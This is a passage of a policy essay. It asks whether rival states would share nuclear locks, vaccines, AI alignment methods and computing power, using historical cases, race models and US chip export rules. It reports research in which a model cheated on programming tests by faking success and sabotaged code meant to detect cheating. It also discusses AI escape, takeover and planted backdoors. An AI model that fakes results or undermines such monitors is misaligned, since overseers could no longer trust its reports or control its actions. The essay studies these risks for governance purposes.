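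The law was part of the reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to help a state acquire nuclear weapons unless that state had tested one before 1967, and Pakistan's first tests were in 1998. But American officials had found ways around legal limits before. In the 1970s French scientists described their work to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice known as "negative guidance". According to the National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, Nixon approved help for France in 1971 with nuclear safety and with making its existing missiles more reliable, but not with new missiles. Even with an ally, the Americans tried to keep help with safety separate from help that would add military strength, but the French were soon pressing for information on smaller warheads and submarine-launched missiles.

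RAND reports that American policymakers also worried about how Pakistan would respond to the locks. They expected it to keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt surer of controlling them. Invented figures show how this could make everyone less safe. Suppose Pakistan keeps 10 weapons ready, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an unauthorised launch. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If locks cut the risk from each weapon by four-fifths but Pakistan responds by keeping 100 weapons ready, the total doubles to about 1 in 500. In this example, the locks would reduce the danger only if Pakistan kept fewer than 50 weapons ready.

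Pakistan had doubts too, because its officers feared American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. In the end, the United States spent about $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for guards.

The US refusals to China and Pakistan are better evidence than the exclusion of the Soviet Union from the bomb project, because the United States had something to lose by refusing. Chinese and Pakistani weapons may have been less well controlled as a result, though it is hard to say by how much, because both countries developed their own controls and neither publishes the details.

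### Vaccines and a secret weapon

In 1967, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million of them. The United States and the Soviet Union had both eliminated it at home, but travellers could bring it back, as one did from India to Moscow in the winter of 1959–60.

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union initially offered 25 million doses of vaccine and eventually donated more than a billion. The United States was more interested in malaria then, but it later paid for a large campaign in West and Central Africa and sent many specialists. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the expanded WHO programme from 1967. By Henderson's account, the head of the WHO expected the programme to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the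 United States would take some of the blame.

It did not fail. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Neither superpower gave up much by helping. Vaccine is nearly useless for anything except protecting the people who receive it, and most doses went to countries that neither superpower expected to fight. Each also needed the other to succeed, because eradication is a weakest-link task in which a single infected country can reinfect the rest. Rivalry may even have helped, because both governments wanted to look generous to newly independent countries.

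All this time, the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the military stockpiled many tonnes of the virus, grown from a strain that Soviet doctors had brought home from India. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. A retired Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on a nearby island, though some researchers think the infection came from elsewhere. Moscow did not report the outbreak to the WHO, which was trying to trace every case in the world.

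The joint campaign against smallpox made the virus more dangerous as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating people as the disease disappeared. The United States ended routine vaccination in the early 1970s, so each year more Americans had no protection against a virus that the Soviet military was storing. If the American government had known about the stockpile, it would still have had good reason to help vaccinate India, but it might have thought harder about when to stop vaccinating at home.

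The case is hard to interpret because the Americans did not know that the Soviet government was preparing to use the disease as a weapon while the two countries cooperated smoothly. Had Washington found out in 1971, Congress might well have refused to fund a joint project with Moscow, even one that did not help the weapons programme at all. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that rivals will share a defence with little military value, but we can learn little from it about how much known hostility such an arrangement can survive.

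### Indonesia's influenza viruses

In the mid-2000s, health officials around the world feared that a strain of bird flu called H5N1 would begin to spread easily between people. Indonesia was the worst affected country. In 2006 the virus killed 45 of the 55 Indonesians known to have caught it.

For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples free to a WHO network. Its scientists tracked how the viruses were changing and prepared strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without her government's agreement. In a pandemic, Indonesia could hardly have afforded such a vaccine, and it might not have been able to get any, because richer countries had already ordered most of what the factories could make. Indonesia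 stopped sharing its samples, and for several years it sent very few abroad.

Supari also suggested that the United States could turn the viruses into weapons, pointing out that Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, held a database of influenza genes. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, called the suggestion "the nuttiest idea" he had ever heard. The suspicion was far-fetched, but a minister who distrusts the recipient of a sample cannot easily check what a laboratory on another continent does with it.

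Her main complaint was about price. Supari wanted Indonesia to have more vaccine, whereas a government worried about relative gains would have wanted other countries to have less. She had a resource that others needed and withheld it until they offered better terms, the kind of hard bargaining that Fearon described. Her tactics put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because scientists without access to the latest viruses were less able to make a vaccine that would work against them.

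WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, a vaccine company that wants virus samples from the WHO's flu network has to sign a contract accepting at least two commitments from a list of six. One is to give the WHO at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, and another is to reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, and their share was about $28 million a year at the start.

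No influenza pandemic had tested these promises by 2025. They bind companies, and a government could still ban exports to keep every dose for its own people. Still, most of the dispute over sending samples ended once poorer countries were promised something in return. Better terms would not have had that effect if Indonesia's real aim had been to keep other countries weak.

### What separates sharing from refusal?

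Several governments shared one thing and withheld another, so comparing individual exchanges is more useful than comparing whole cases. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Exchange | Common danger | Use against the giver | Who was ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetron, Britain to United States, 1940 | Extreme for Britain, more distant for the United States | High, but war between them was very unlikely | Britain | Shared |
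| Atomic research, United States to Britain, 1943 | Large | High, mostly after the war | United States | Restricted in January, largely restored in August |
| Atomic research, United States and Britain to Soviet Union | Large | Very high | United States | Withheld, while trucks, food and some radar went ahead |
| Early PALs, United States to Soviet Union | Extreme | Low | United States | Basic idea shared; accounts differ on the rest |
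| Later PALs, United States to China, 1990s | Large | Moderate, through warhead secrets | United States | Withheld |
| PALs, United States to Pakistan, after 2001 | Serious | Low, though readiness might rise | United States | Withheld; guards and equipment offered instead |
| Smallpox vaccine and field work | Huge for poor countries, modest for the superpowers | Very low | Soviet Union in vaccine supply, United States in funding | Shared, while Moscow hid its weapons programme |
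| Influenza viruses, Indonesia to the WHO network, 2007 | Uncertain, possibly extreme | Low | Indonesia had the viruses, richer countries the factories | Withheld, then tied to benefits in 2011 |

The size of the danger does not predict well whether rivals shared. Governments refused to share when the danger was large, and the superpowers cooperated on smallpox when it hardly threatened them. Knowing who was ahead doesn't help much either, because a government with a defence to give away is usually ahead in that field. But being ahead does seem to affect who wants a deal. Britain was unenthusiastic about merging atomic research in 1941, when it was ahead, and anxious for a merger a year later.

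Whether the recipient could use the help against the giver best explains these cases, provided we also consider whether the giver expected a conflict. Governments shared vaccines and simple locks with an enemy, and radar with a friend. They withheld the bomb from a likely enemy, and complex locks from a country that might become an enemy. This roughly matches what Powell's model predicts. Pakistan and Indonesia are the exceptions. The Americans had little reason to fear that Pakistan would use locks as weapons against them, and Indonesia was holding out for better terms.

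Other motives, most obviously secrecy, could explain many of the same refusals. In 1943 the Americans were worried about leaks, and they had recently learned that Britain had agreed to exchange information on new weapons with the Soviet Union. Even a government that trusted its partner's intentions might refuse to share if it thought the partner careless. Commerce played a part in the quarrel with Britain and a larger one in the quarrel with Indonesia. Domestic politics also mattered. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted in 1946 to end the exchange, so they can hardly have been weighing its terms. Each of these motives would have produced a refusal without any concern about relative gains, and officials probably felt several at once.

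Four cases are also too few to test so many explanations. Suppose a researcher records each case as sharing or refusal and tries four explanations, each no better than a coin toss at predicting a result. The chance that at least one will match all four results is still about 23 per cent. The judgements about usefulness also come from people who already know what happened, and they may be inclined to call a technology dangerous because a government refused to share it.

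Another problem is that these famous cases are ones that left records. Historians can study the Tizard mission because it went ahead, and the Quebec dispute because the two sides argued about it in writing. If an official once considered offering a rival some useful protection but said nothing because he was sure his minister would refuse, there would be no record of it.

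## Would rivals share methods for making AI systems safe?

A method for making AI systems obey their operators seems easy to share. It doesn't find flaws in software or break into anything. Estmark would use it to keep its own systems from escaping, and an escape in Estmark would also threaten Norland. Coded locks on nuclear weapons seemed harmless for much the same reason, and the United States at least told Soviet officials that such locks worked.

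But an alignment method makes an AI system more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Estmark's air force will not let an AI system fly its bombers if the system might pick its own targets. If Norland supplies a method that makes the system follow orders, the method removes a danger to everybody, but also Estmark's main reason for not letting the system fly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, note that major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes. Similarly, a bank will not let an AI agent move money until it trusts the agent to follow instructions.

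### How training for obedience made models more useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned language models into usable assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to help. If someone types a question about the capital of Peru, the model may continue with more quiz questions instead of answering.

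RLHF usually has three steps. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to the same request, people rank them, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and it puts the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

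1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and two points means 88 per cent. In the last step, the language model answers new requests, and an algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score well. The algorithm also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, because otherwise the model tends to find strange answers that score highly but that nobody would want.

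In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this technique to build InstructGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model knew no more than GPT-3 but was better at doing what people asked, which mattered more to most users. Training the largest InstructGPT this way took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

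OpenAI's researchers presented this method as work on alignment, and it was. InstructGPT made up facts less often and, when told to be respectful, produced less abusive text. But a government that had received the method in 2021 would also have gained the equivalent of a much larger model for very little money. OpenAI published the method, and companies in China and elsewhere adopted it. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an algorithm that needs less computing power for the last step, and researchers in other countries took it up.

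### Does all safety work raise capability?

InstructGPT is old for the field, and newer safety methods vary a lot in how much strength they add, with some adding none. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In automated tests, the screens cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden help from 86 per cent to about 4 per cent. They also raised the cost of running the model by roughly a quarter and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. If Norland gave Estmark these screens, Estmark's models would be harder for criminals to misuse and a little more expensive to run.

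Other methods make a model less capable, so a rival would hardly get stronger by copying them. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in *Safety Tax* (2025) that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their scores on reasoning problems.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes both kinds of remedy. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a test report success when the program had not worked. The model then began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Preventing the cheating prevented this wider misbehaviour, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, although it went on cheating there. Preventing the cheating would give Estmark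 a safer model that is also a better programmer, whereas permitting it would give Estmark a model that is less likely to act against its operators but still fakes its test results.

Whether safety work raises capability therefore depends on the method. A method that makes a model try harder to do what its user wants will usually strengthen whoever holds it, while one that stops the model from doing something its user might want usually won't. Loss of control mostly comes from a model not trying to do what its user wants, so the methods that would help most against an escaped agent are probably the ones a rival would most like to have.

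### Four risks in four kinds of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published by Ben Bucknall and 21 colleagues in April 2025, is the fullest attempt to sort safety research by how risky it is for the country sharing it. They consider four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a country would dislike if it wanted those advances to itself. It might help the rival more than the country itself, either through the results or through access to people and equipment. It might reveal secrets outside AI. For example, two countries estimating how well AI could attack their power grids would each have to describe their own grid. And it might let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system.

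They rate these risks for four kinds of work. Verification is ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. Protocols are written rules and good practices. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations test what a system can do and how safely it behaves. Their ratings and reasons follow.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
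|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal: it mostly confirms claims about a system and does not improve it | Minimal: partners can limit checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may reveal their design, though some methods avoid this | Minimal to moderate: a rival could build in a way to fake compliance, but open development and rewards for finding bugs would help to expose it |
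| **Protocols** | Minimal: they record what people already know | Minimal: partners can keep to shared knowledge | Minimal: partners can leave out sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes bend standards to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research, but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own systems, but partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared compute or plant backdoors |
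| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate: tests may include ways to draw out dangerous abilities, but add little to the frontier | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those ways too | Moderate: testing for weapons or hacking skills takes specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give access to a model, though harm would probably not go wholly unnoticed |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. None of the 16 ratings is higher than moderate.

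The cautious ratings for evaluations make sense, even though a test does not itself improve a model. A good tester tries to find out the most a model can do, and anyone can reuse the techniques for doing so. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many problems. Evaluators use this instruction to measure a model's limits, and developers build it into their products. A country that wants a dangerous skill can also use a test for that skill to see whether it is getting closer.

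The ratings rest on expert reasoning about examples, not on an experiment or a count of how often past projects leaked secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also leave weighing the benefits of cooperation to later work. That makes the table a poor guide to what Norland should share, because the exchanges that give least away may also achieve least.

In the earlier calculation, Norland held 60 of 100 units of power and faced a 30 per cent risk of an AI takeover, so it could expect 42 units. Joint protocols might leave the balance of power unchanged and cut the risk to 29 per cent, which would raise Norland's expected power to 42.6. Sharing an alignment method might cut the risk to 15 per cent but lower Norland's share to 55, because Estmark's systems would become more useful. Norland could then expect 46.75. On these invented numbers, sharing the alignment method is a much better deal for Norland,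 even though it has the worse risk rating.

Alignment methods are also missing from the table. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF, partly as an example of safety work that improves performance, but do not rate it. An unpublished successor to RLHF would get mixed results on their four questions. It would score badly on the risk of advancing AI everywhere, and worse on the risk of helping the rival if Estmark had nothing like it. It would reveal few secrets about power grids or weapons. Estmark's engineers would prefer a written description of the method to a finished reward model, because a description would give Norland little chance of sabotage, whereas Norland could have trained the model to favour bad answers on some subjects.

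Governments may not have much say in whether these methods are shared. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors on American papers about AI safety. Most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author, but anyone can read the published ones. A government can withhold a method only if the company or laboratory that found it has kept it secret.

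### Does cheaper safety make everyone safer?

Sharing a safety method may not lower the danger, because a country may respond to safer technology by using it more boldly, as a driver with better brakes may go faster. So far we have assumed that sharing does lower the danger, and have considered only how much power a country might lose by sharing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is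 as bad for a team as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, there is a limit to how cautious the leader can be. Suppose Norland and Estmark are two such teams, with Norland 0.2 ahead and an enmity of 0.5. If Norland chooses a safety of 0.4, Estmark can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which gives it slightly less than a 20 per cent chance of a working AI. Letting Norland win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to Estmark, so it has no reason to overtake. If Norland were any more careful, Estmark would do better to undercut it. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example it is 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent.

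Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. If sharing halved the enmity to 0.25, Norland could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But sharing a dual-use method might also shrink Norland's lead. If the lead also fell from 0.2 to 0.1, Norland's safety would stay at 0.4.

Knowing more can also raise the risk of disaster in this model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 per cent if both teams know both, because teams that find they are nearly level cut their precautions. A government that shares its best safety work may reveal how advanced its systems are.

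Armstrong and colleagues did not model a better safety method, but one is easy to add. If a method halves the speed that teams lose by being careful, each team's score becomes c − s/2, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety. This ranks the teams as if capability mattered twice as much. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the chance of a disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent. In this model, reducing the speed lost to safety for all the teams never raises the danger, because one of them will build the AI whatever happens.

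### When a safer technology tempts states to use it

Stafford and colleagues let states wait, which changes the answer. Two states compete for a strategic advantage from a risky technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can hold off, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk, so waiting may be worthwhile. Each state loses 1 unit of utility in a disaster and e units if it loses the contest, where e is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

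A simplified example with one decision shows what can go wrong. Estmark is choosing between a cautious and a powerful version of an AI system for directing its forces. The cautious version has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of winning the contest with Norland. The powerful version has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but its chance of causing a disaster depends on how good the safety methods are. The harm to Estmark is 100 from a disaster, and from losing the contest it is 30 if the rivalry is mild and 60 if it is bitter.

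| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | Estmark's choice in a mild rivalry | Resulting danger | Estmark's choice in a bitter rivalry | Resulting danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | cautious version | 2% | powerful version | 20% |
| 12% | powerful version | 12% | powerful version | 12% |
| 1% | powerful version | 1% | powerful version | 1% |

In the mild rivalry, Estmark's expected loss with the cautious version is 19.4, counting both the possible disaster and the possible defeat. With the powerful version, it is 23 if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and 17.4 if the chance is 12 per cent. So if Norland shares a method that cuts the chance from 20 per cent to 12, Estmark switches from the cautious version to the powerful one, and the chance of disaster facing both countries rises from 2 per cent to 12. A method that cut the powerful version's risk to 1 per cent would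 have made them safer. In the bitter rivalry, Estmark already uses the powerful version, so any reduction in its risk makes both countries safer.

The full model has the same pattern. In one example, Stafford and colleagues start one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, with an enmity of 0.3. When the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster per use, both states can hold off while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds off, but the leader does not. Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Better safety methods can therefore raise the overall risk as they bring the chance of disaster per use down past each threshold, and lower it once that chance is well below both.

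A new safety method backfires only if three conditions hold. The states must be holding back from the riskiest version because it is too dangerous. The method must make that version safe enough to tempt them but still riskier than what they were doing before. Their enmity must also be low enough that they were holding back in the first place. The proof for two evenly matched states also requires the weaker version to be fairly safe and neither too good nor too bad at winning.

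Stafford and colleagues found similar results when they added more states, confined the disaster to the state that caused it, or removed the perfectly safe third level. They assumed that knowledge grows at a fixed rate and requires no resources, and that states settle on the least dangerous outcome that makes sense for all of them. The last assumption is optimistic, so real rivals might take more risk than the model predicts.

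Other modelling supports the mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a study by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh of two firms that choose how fast to advance while either could cause a disaster for both. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder to agree on a slower pace, which is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that ignorance is safest. This disagreement matters for sharing because a government can hardly exchange safety methods without revealing something about its systems.

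### Helping the laggard

An alignment method may help Estmark catch up as well as make its systems safer. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard catching up could reduce the danger or increase it. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology still has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles on that technology. Catching up then lets it get the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls. If enmity is lower, or the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling, it waits until it has caught up, and the risk rises when it joins in.

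*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that rivals take more risks when they are losing. In the game it used, players could choose safe or unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments differ from players in an experiment because they have armies and safety agencies, but the result makes it harder to assume that the country behind will be careful because it has less to lose.

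So a wide lead can be less safe than Norland's generals may think. If Estmark is far enough behind to be frightened but close enough to have a chance of catching up, withholding a method keeps it where it is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

### When withholding is self-harm

The case for sharing is simplest when Estmark is already running a dangerous system. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. A state could share it if doing so reduced the risk to the world and revealed no sensitive information. If an AI that escapes in Estmark can also take over Norland, protection is only as strong as the weakest link, and by refusing to share the technique Norland mostly accepts a danger it could have removed.

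Norland's decision then depends on what Estmark would do without the method. In the example above, a bitter Estmark is using the powerful version at a 20 per cent risk, so Norland can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 units if it refuses to help. If sharing lowers Norland's part from 60 to 55, it can expect 48.4 units with the method that cuts the risk to 12 per cent and about 54.5 with the one that cuts it to 1 per cent, so it should share either of them. If Estmark were still using the cautious version at a 2 per cent risk, Norland could expect 58.8 units without sharing, more than it would get by sharing either method.

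These sums leave out Norland's concern about relative gains, which would have to be much stronger to make Norland refuse to share the better method. With a bitter Estmark, the 12 per cent method gives Norland 0.4 and Estmark 7.6, so Norland refuses if its sensitivity coefficient is above about 0.06. The 1 per cent method gives Norland about 6.5 and Estmark about 12.6, so Norland refuses only if the coefficient is above about 1.06.

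So a half-finished safety method is easiest to share between the rivals it is least likely to make safer. Friendly rivals would share it readily, but they are the most likely to be holding back already, and the method might tempt them to stop holding back. Bitter rivals are less likely to be holding back, so almost any improvement would make them safer, but they will mind most about each other's gains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. If that is right, rivals who wait until the danger is obvious may find that nobody is willing to share by then.

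Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker technology safer so that states choose it over a stronger one. This is sensible if rivals are refraining from deploying the dangerous version, but bad advice if they have already deployed it, because every month of delay leaves an unsafe system running. Governments would need good intelligence about each other's AI programmes to know which situation they were in, and they are least likely to have it in a secretive race.

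Some of the same researchers have doubts about relying on methods alone. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a hypothetical case in which somebody finds a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tells every relevant company and government. Whether the world is then safer depends on what those companies and governments build next. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how people deploy it, though it notes several other ways such research can reduce risk.

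Norland could try to make its help conditional. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the leader shares a stream of discoveries, it can withhold later ones if the other side breaks its word. If Norland had only a single alignment method to share, it would have nothing left to withhold once Estmark knew how the method worked.

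## Would rivals share computing power and access to powerful defensive models?

Compute ought to be easier to lend than an alignment method because it is easier to take back. If Estmark runs its defences on machines in Norland, Norland can switch those machines off. But compute also has more uses than any other defence, including building the kind of AI system that both countries fear.

A country fighting a runaway agent would need compute for several jobs. Its engineers would run new AI systems through thousands of tasks to look for misbehaviour, use other models to monitor deployed systems, and find and patch software flaws. They might also run aligned systems, such as agents that hunt the escaped one.

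### The same chips can train a new model

All these jobs consist mainly of running models. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word, or part of a word, that it reads or writes. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Running and training use the same kind of operations, so a data centre that can do one can usually do the other. Some companies make chips that run models well but train them badly, but those chips would run an attacking agent as well as a defending one.

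Suppose Norland gives Estmark 100,000 H100s for testing and monitoring. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, introduced in 2022. It can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Estmark might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Together the chips would perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19

operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Estmark's chips could do that many in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. If Estmark stopped testing on New Year's Day, it could have a model of that size before the end of May, and over four years the chips could train ten. It would also need data, engineers and as much electricity as a small city, but a country with its own AI companies probably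 has those already.

### Giving chips or lending hours

Norland could instead keep the chips and let Estmark's engineers use them over the internet for a fixed number of hours. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours. If Norland lent 10 million chip-hours, Estmark could do a great deal of testing but could complete less than 3 per cent of such a run. Norland could also end the access at any time.

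But a meter counts computing hours without showing what they are used for. Estmark might use them to retrain an existing model to attack, which takes far less computing than building a new one. Bucknall and colleagues took this kind of misuse into account when they rated shared infrastructure.

In an earlier example, the chance of an escape was 5 per cent in Norland and 26 per cent in Estmark. The table adds invented figures for how compute might change Estmark's chance and the balance of power.

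| What Norland does | Chance of an escape in Estmark | Norland's share of power | Norland can expect | Estmark can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | 26% | 60 | 42.2 | 28.1 |
| Lends hours, which Estmark uses for testing | 15% | 58 | 46.8 | 33.9 |
| Gives chips, which Estmark uses for testing | 15% | 55 | 44.4 | 36.3 |
| Gives chips, which Estmark uses to train new models | 35% | 40 | 24.7 | 37.1 |

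Training new models would make Estmark the stronger country. Once it has the chips, it therefore does slightly better by training than by testing, even though training more than doubles the chance of an escape. If Norland foresees this, it will keep the chips and lend Estmark hours on them instead.

Norland has a reason to keep its chips even if it ignores the balance of power. Even if its share stayed at 60 whatever Estmark did, new models in Estmark would cut Norland's expected payoff from 42.2 to 37.1, because an escape would be more likely. So a country may withhold chips only because it doesn't want a careless neighbour to build dangerous models. From the outside, this looks the same as withholding them to stay ahead, which makes real chip controls harder to interpret than a refusal to share a coded lock.

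Estmark would rather have the chips than borrow time on Norland's machines. If it tested its models there, Norland might learn how the models worked and could end the loan in the middle of a crisis. A well-designed arrangement can reduce both problems, but a government in Estmark's position would want to see the design before agreeing.

### What American rules allow

American export law long treated exporting chips very differently from renting out computing time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent access to one in a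 third country.

US officials were already uneasy about rivals' access to computing power. In a policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and certain other countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the bureau also reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, wherever the company is located.

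The rules for sales to China itself depend on how advanced the chip is. Washington has not let Nvidia sell Blackwells, the generation after the H200, but since January it has reviewed H200 applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, an independent American laboratory to check the chips, and the Chinese buyer to control who uses them remotely. It also caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number that American customers have received.

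BIS said it wanted to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Governments rarely write a concern about relative gains so plainly into a regulation. A government that cared only about its own supply would need the condition about waiting times but not a comparison with China. The regulation also fits Grieco's formula better than his verbal rule, since Washington was willing to let China gain as long as the United States stayed ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

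The cap lets China buy half as many H200s as American customers have, with no fixed maximum. If American customers have 600,000, China can buy 300,000, enough to do the Grok 4 training run in about 48 days. If they have 2 million, China can buy a million and do it in about two weeks. The United States has the same proportional lead in both cases, but a careless developer in China could do much more damage in the second.

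According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Washington also took a 25 per cent cut of the revenue. That money goes from an American company to the American government. It would offset China's gain, and so make that gain easier to accept, only if Nvidia passed the cost on to Chinese buyers through a higher price.

### The November rule on rented chips

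A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricted renting too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing. Data centres that share their work count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a data centre in Malaysia that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

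Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that somebody will pass them on to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for companies that the American government has approved.

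The limit on renting is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The figures are compatible because each of the more advanced chips uses more of the allowance.

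A company with 750 H100s would need about 53 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but defenders could use the same chips to search a lot of code for flaws. At 40 per cent use, the chips could run a model with 100 billion parameters through 40 million lines of code in under five minutes, assuming about ten tokens a line. That is roughly the size of the core of the Linux operating system. One reading would find few flaws, but the chips could complete a thousand in about three days. Norland could therefore lend Estmark enough compute for serious defensive work without lending enough to train a leading model, though attackers could also use a thousand readings to find flaws to exploit.

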